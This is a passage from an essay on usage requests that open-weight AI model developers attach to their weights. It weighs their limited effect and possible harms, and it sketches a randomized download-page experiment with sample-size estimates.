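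Text inside the downloaded files is more likely to reach those people than a sentence on a web page. A developer could put the request in the metadata of the weights file, so that anyone who copies the file also copies the request. Under Apache 2.0, a request for credit could go in a file called NOTICE, because people have to pass on the attribution notices in that file, but they would not have to pass on a request about how the weights are used.

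A request distributed with the weights helps only if somebody reads it. When Hui and colleagues removed the copyright details from the picture files, many of the AI models chose copyrighted pictures substantially more often. But in about 45% of the violations they examined from the main version of the test, the agent had never opened the details. Software could display the request whenever someone loads the model, although people can remove a message that annoys them, as Debian did with GNU Parallel's citation notice.

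### What a request could make worse

A request can falsely reassure the developer who makes it. In the worked example, it prevents about 2% of the harm. If the developer felt safe enough to skip another safeguard that would have prevented 5%, the request would do more harm than good. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the worst that a well-resourced user could get it to do after altering it. A request doesn't change what such a user could get the model to do, so a developer who follows this advice can't count it as a safeguard.

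A request can also drive away careful users, but evidence from software doesn't give a general figure for this loss. Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects*, identified the licences of more than 100 million projects and examined how activity changed when projects switched licences. The results of switching from a restrictive to a permissive licence varied by programming language. Restrictive software licences also mostly limit how people share code rather than what they use it for, so they may deter different users than a usage request would.

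Careful users are probably the most likely to report safety problems, so a developer who drives them away with a long list of forbidden uses may receive fewer reports.

### An experiment at the download page

A developer could measure the effect of a request by randomly assigning its wording at download. Everyone would get the same weights, licence and factual warnings, and would give an email address. The page would then show one of four versions:

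- no request
- a sentence asking users to credit the model and keep it out of medical decisions
- the same sentence with a reason
- the sentence and reason, with a box to tick as a promise

A month later, the developer would send a reminder to a random half of the people who had seen a request. Colleagues share files, so everyone from the same organisation should see the same version. The results should also include people who left without downloading.

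Measuring use is the hardest part because medical use, unlike credit in public products, often isn't visible. The developer could put a different hidden marker in the weights for each version of the page, so researchers could trace a public copy back to the wording its publisher saw. Skilled users can remove such markers, and the developer should tell everyone that the files contain one. A cloud host could also test the same wordings on its customers and count how often they used the model for medical decisions. Those customers would know that the host could see what they asked the model, so they might comply more than people with private copies.

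Suppose 40% of people who saw no request used the model in an unwanted way, compared with 34% of those who saw one. The request would have prevented 15% of the unwanted use. If 30% of the people shown the request had read it, and they were otherwise like the rest, *c* would be 0.15 / 0.3, or 0.5.

The experiment would need a popular model. Researchers would need about 1,400 traceable products per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in credit from 30% to 35%. If one downloader in 50 released such a product, each version would need about 70,000 downloaders. Gemma 4 31B had about 800,000 downloads in a month, though many of those were probably repeat downloads.

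No realistic version of this experiment could test the weapons forecast. If one user in 10,000 misused the model, researchers would need about 470,000 people in each group to detect even a halving of misuse, and they would have to observe every case of misuse.

A smaller study could come first. Researchers could pay developers to build a medical app and let them choose between two models, one of which came with a request not to use it for medicine. By making the other model slower or less accurate for some developers, the researchers could measure how much performance developers would give up to comply. Developers who knew researchers were watching might comply more than they would at work, so the study would probably overestimate *c*.
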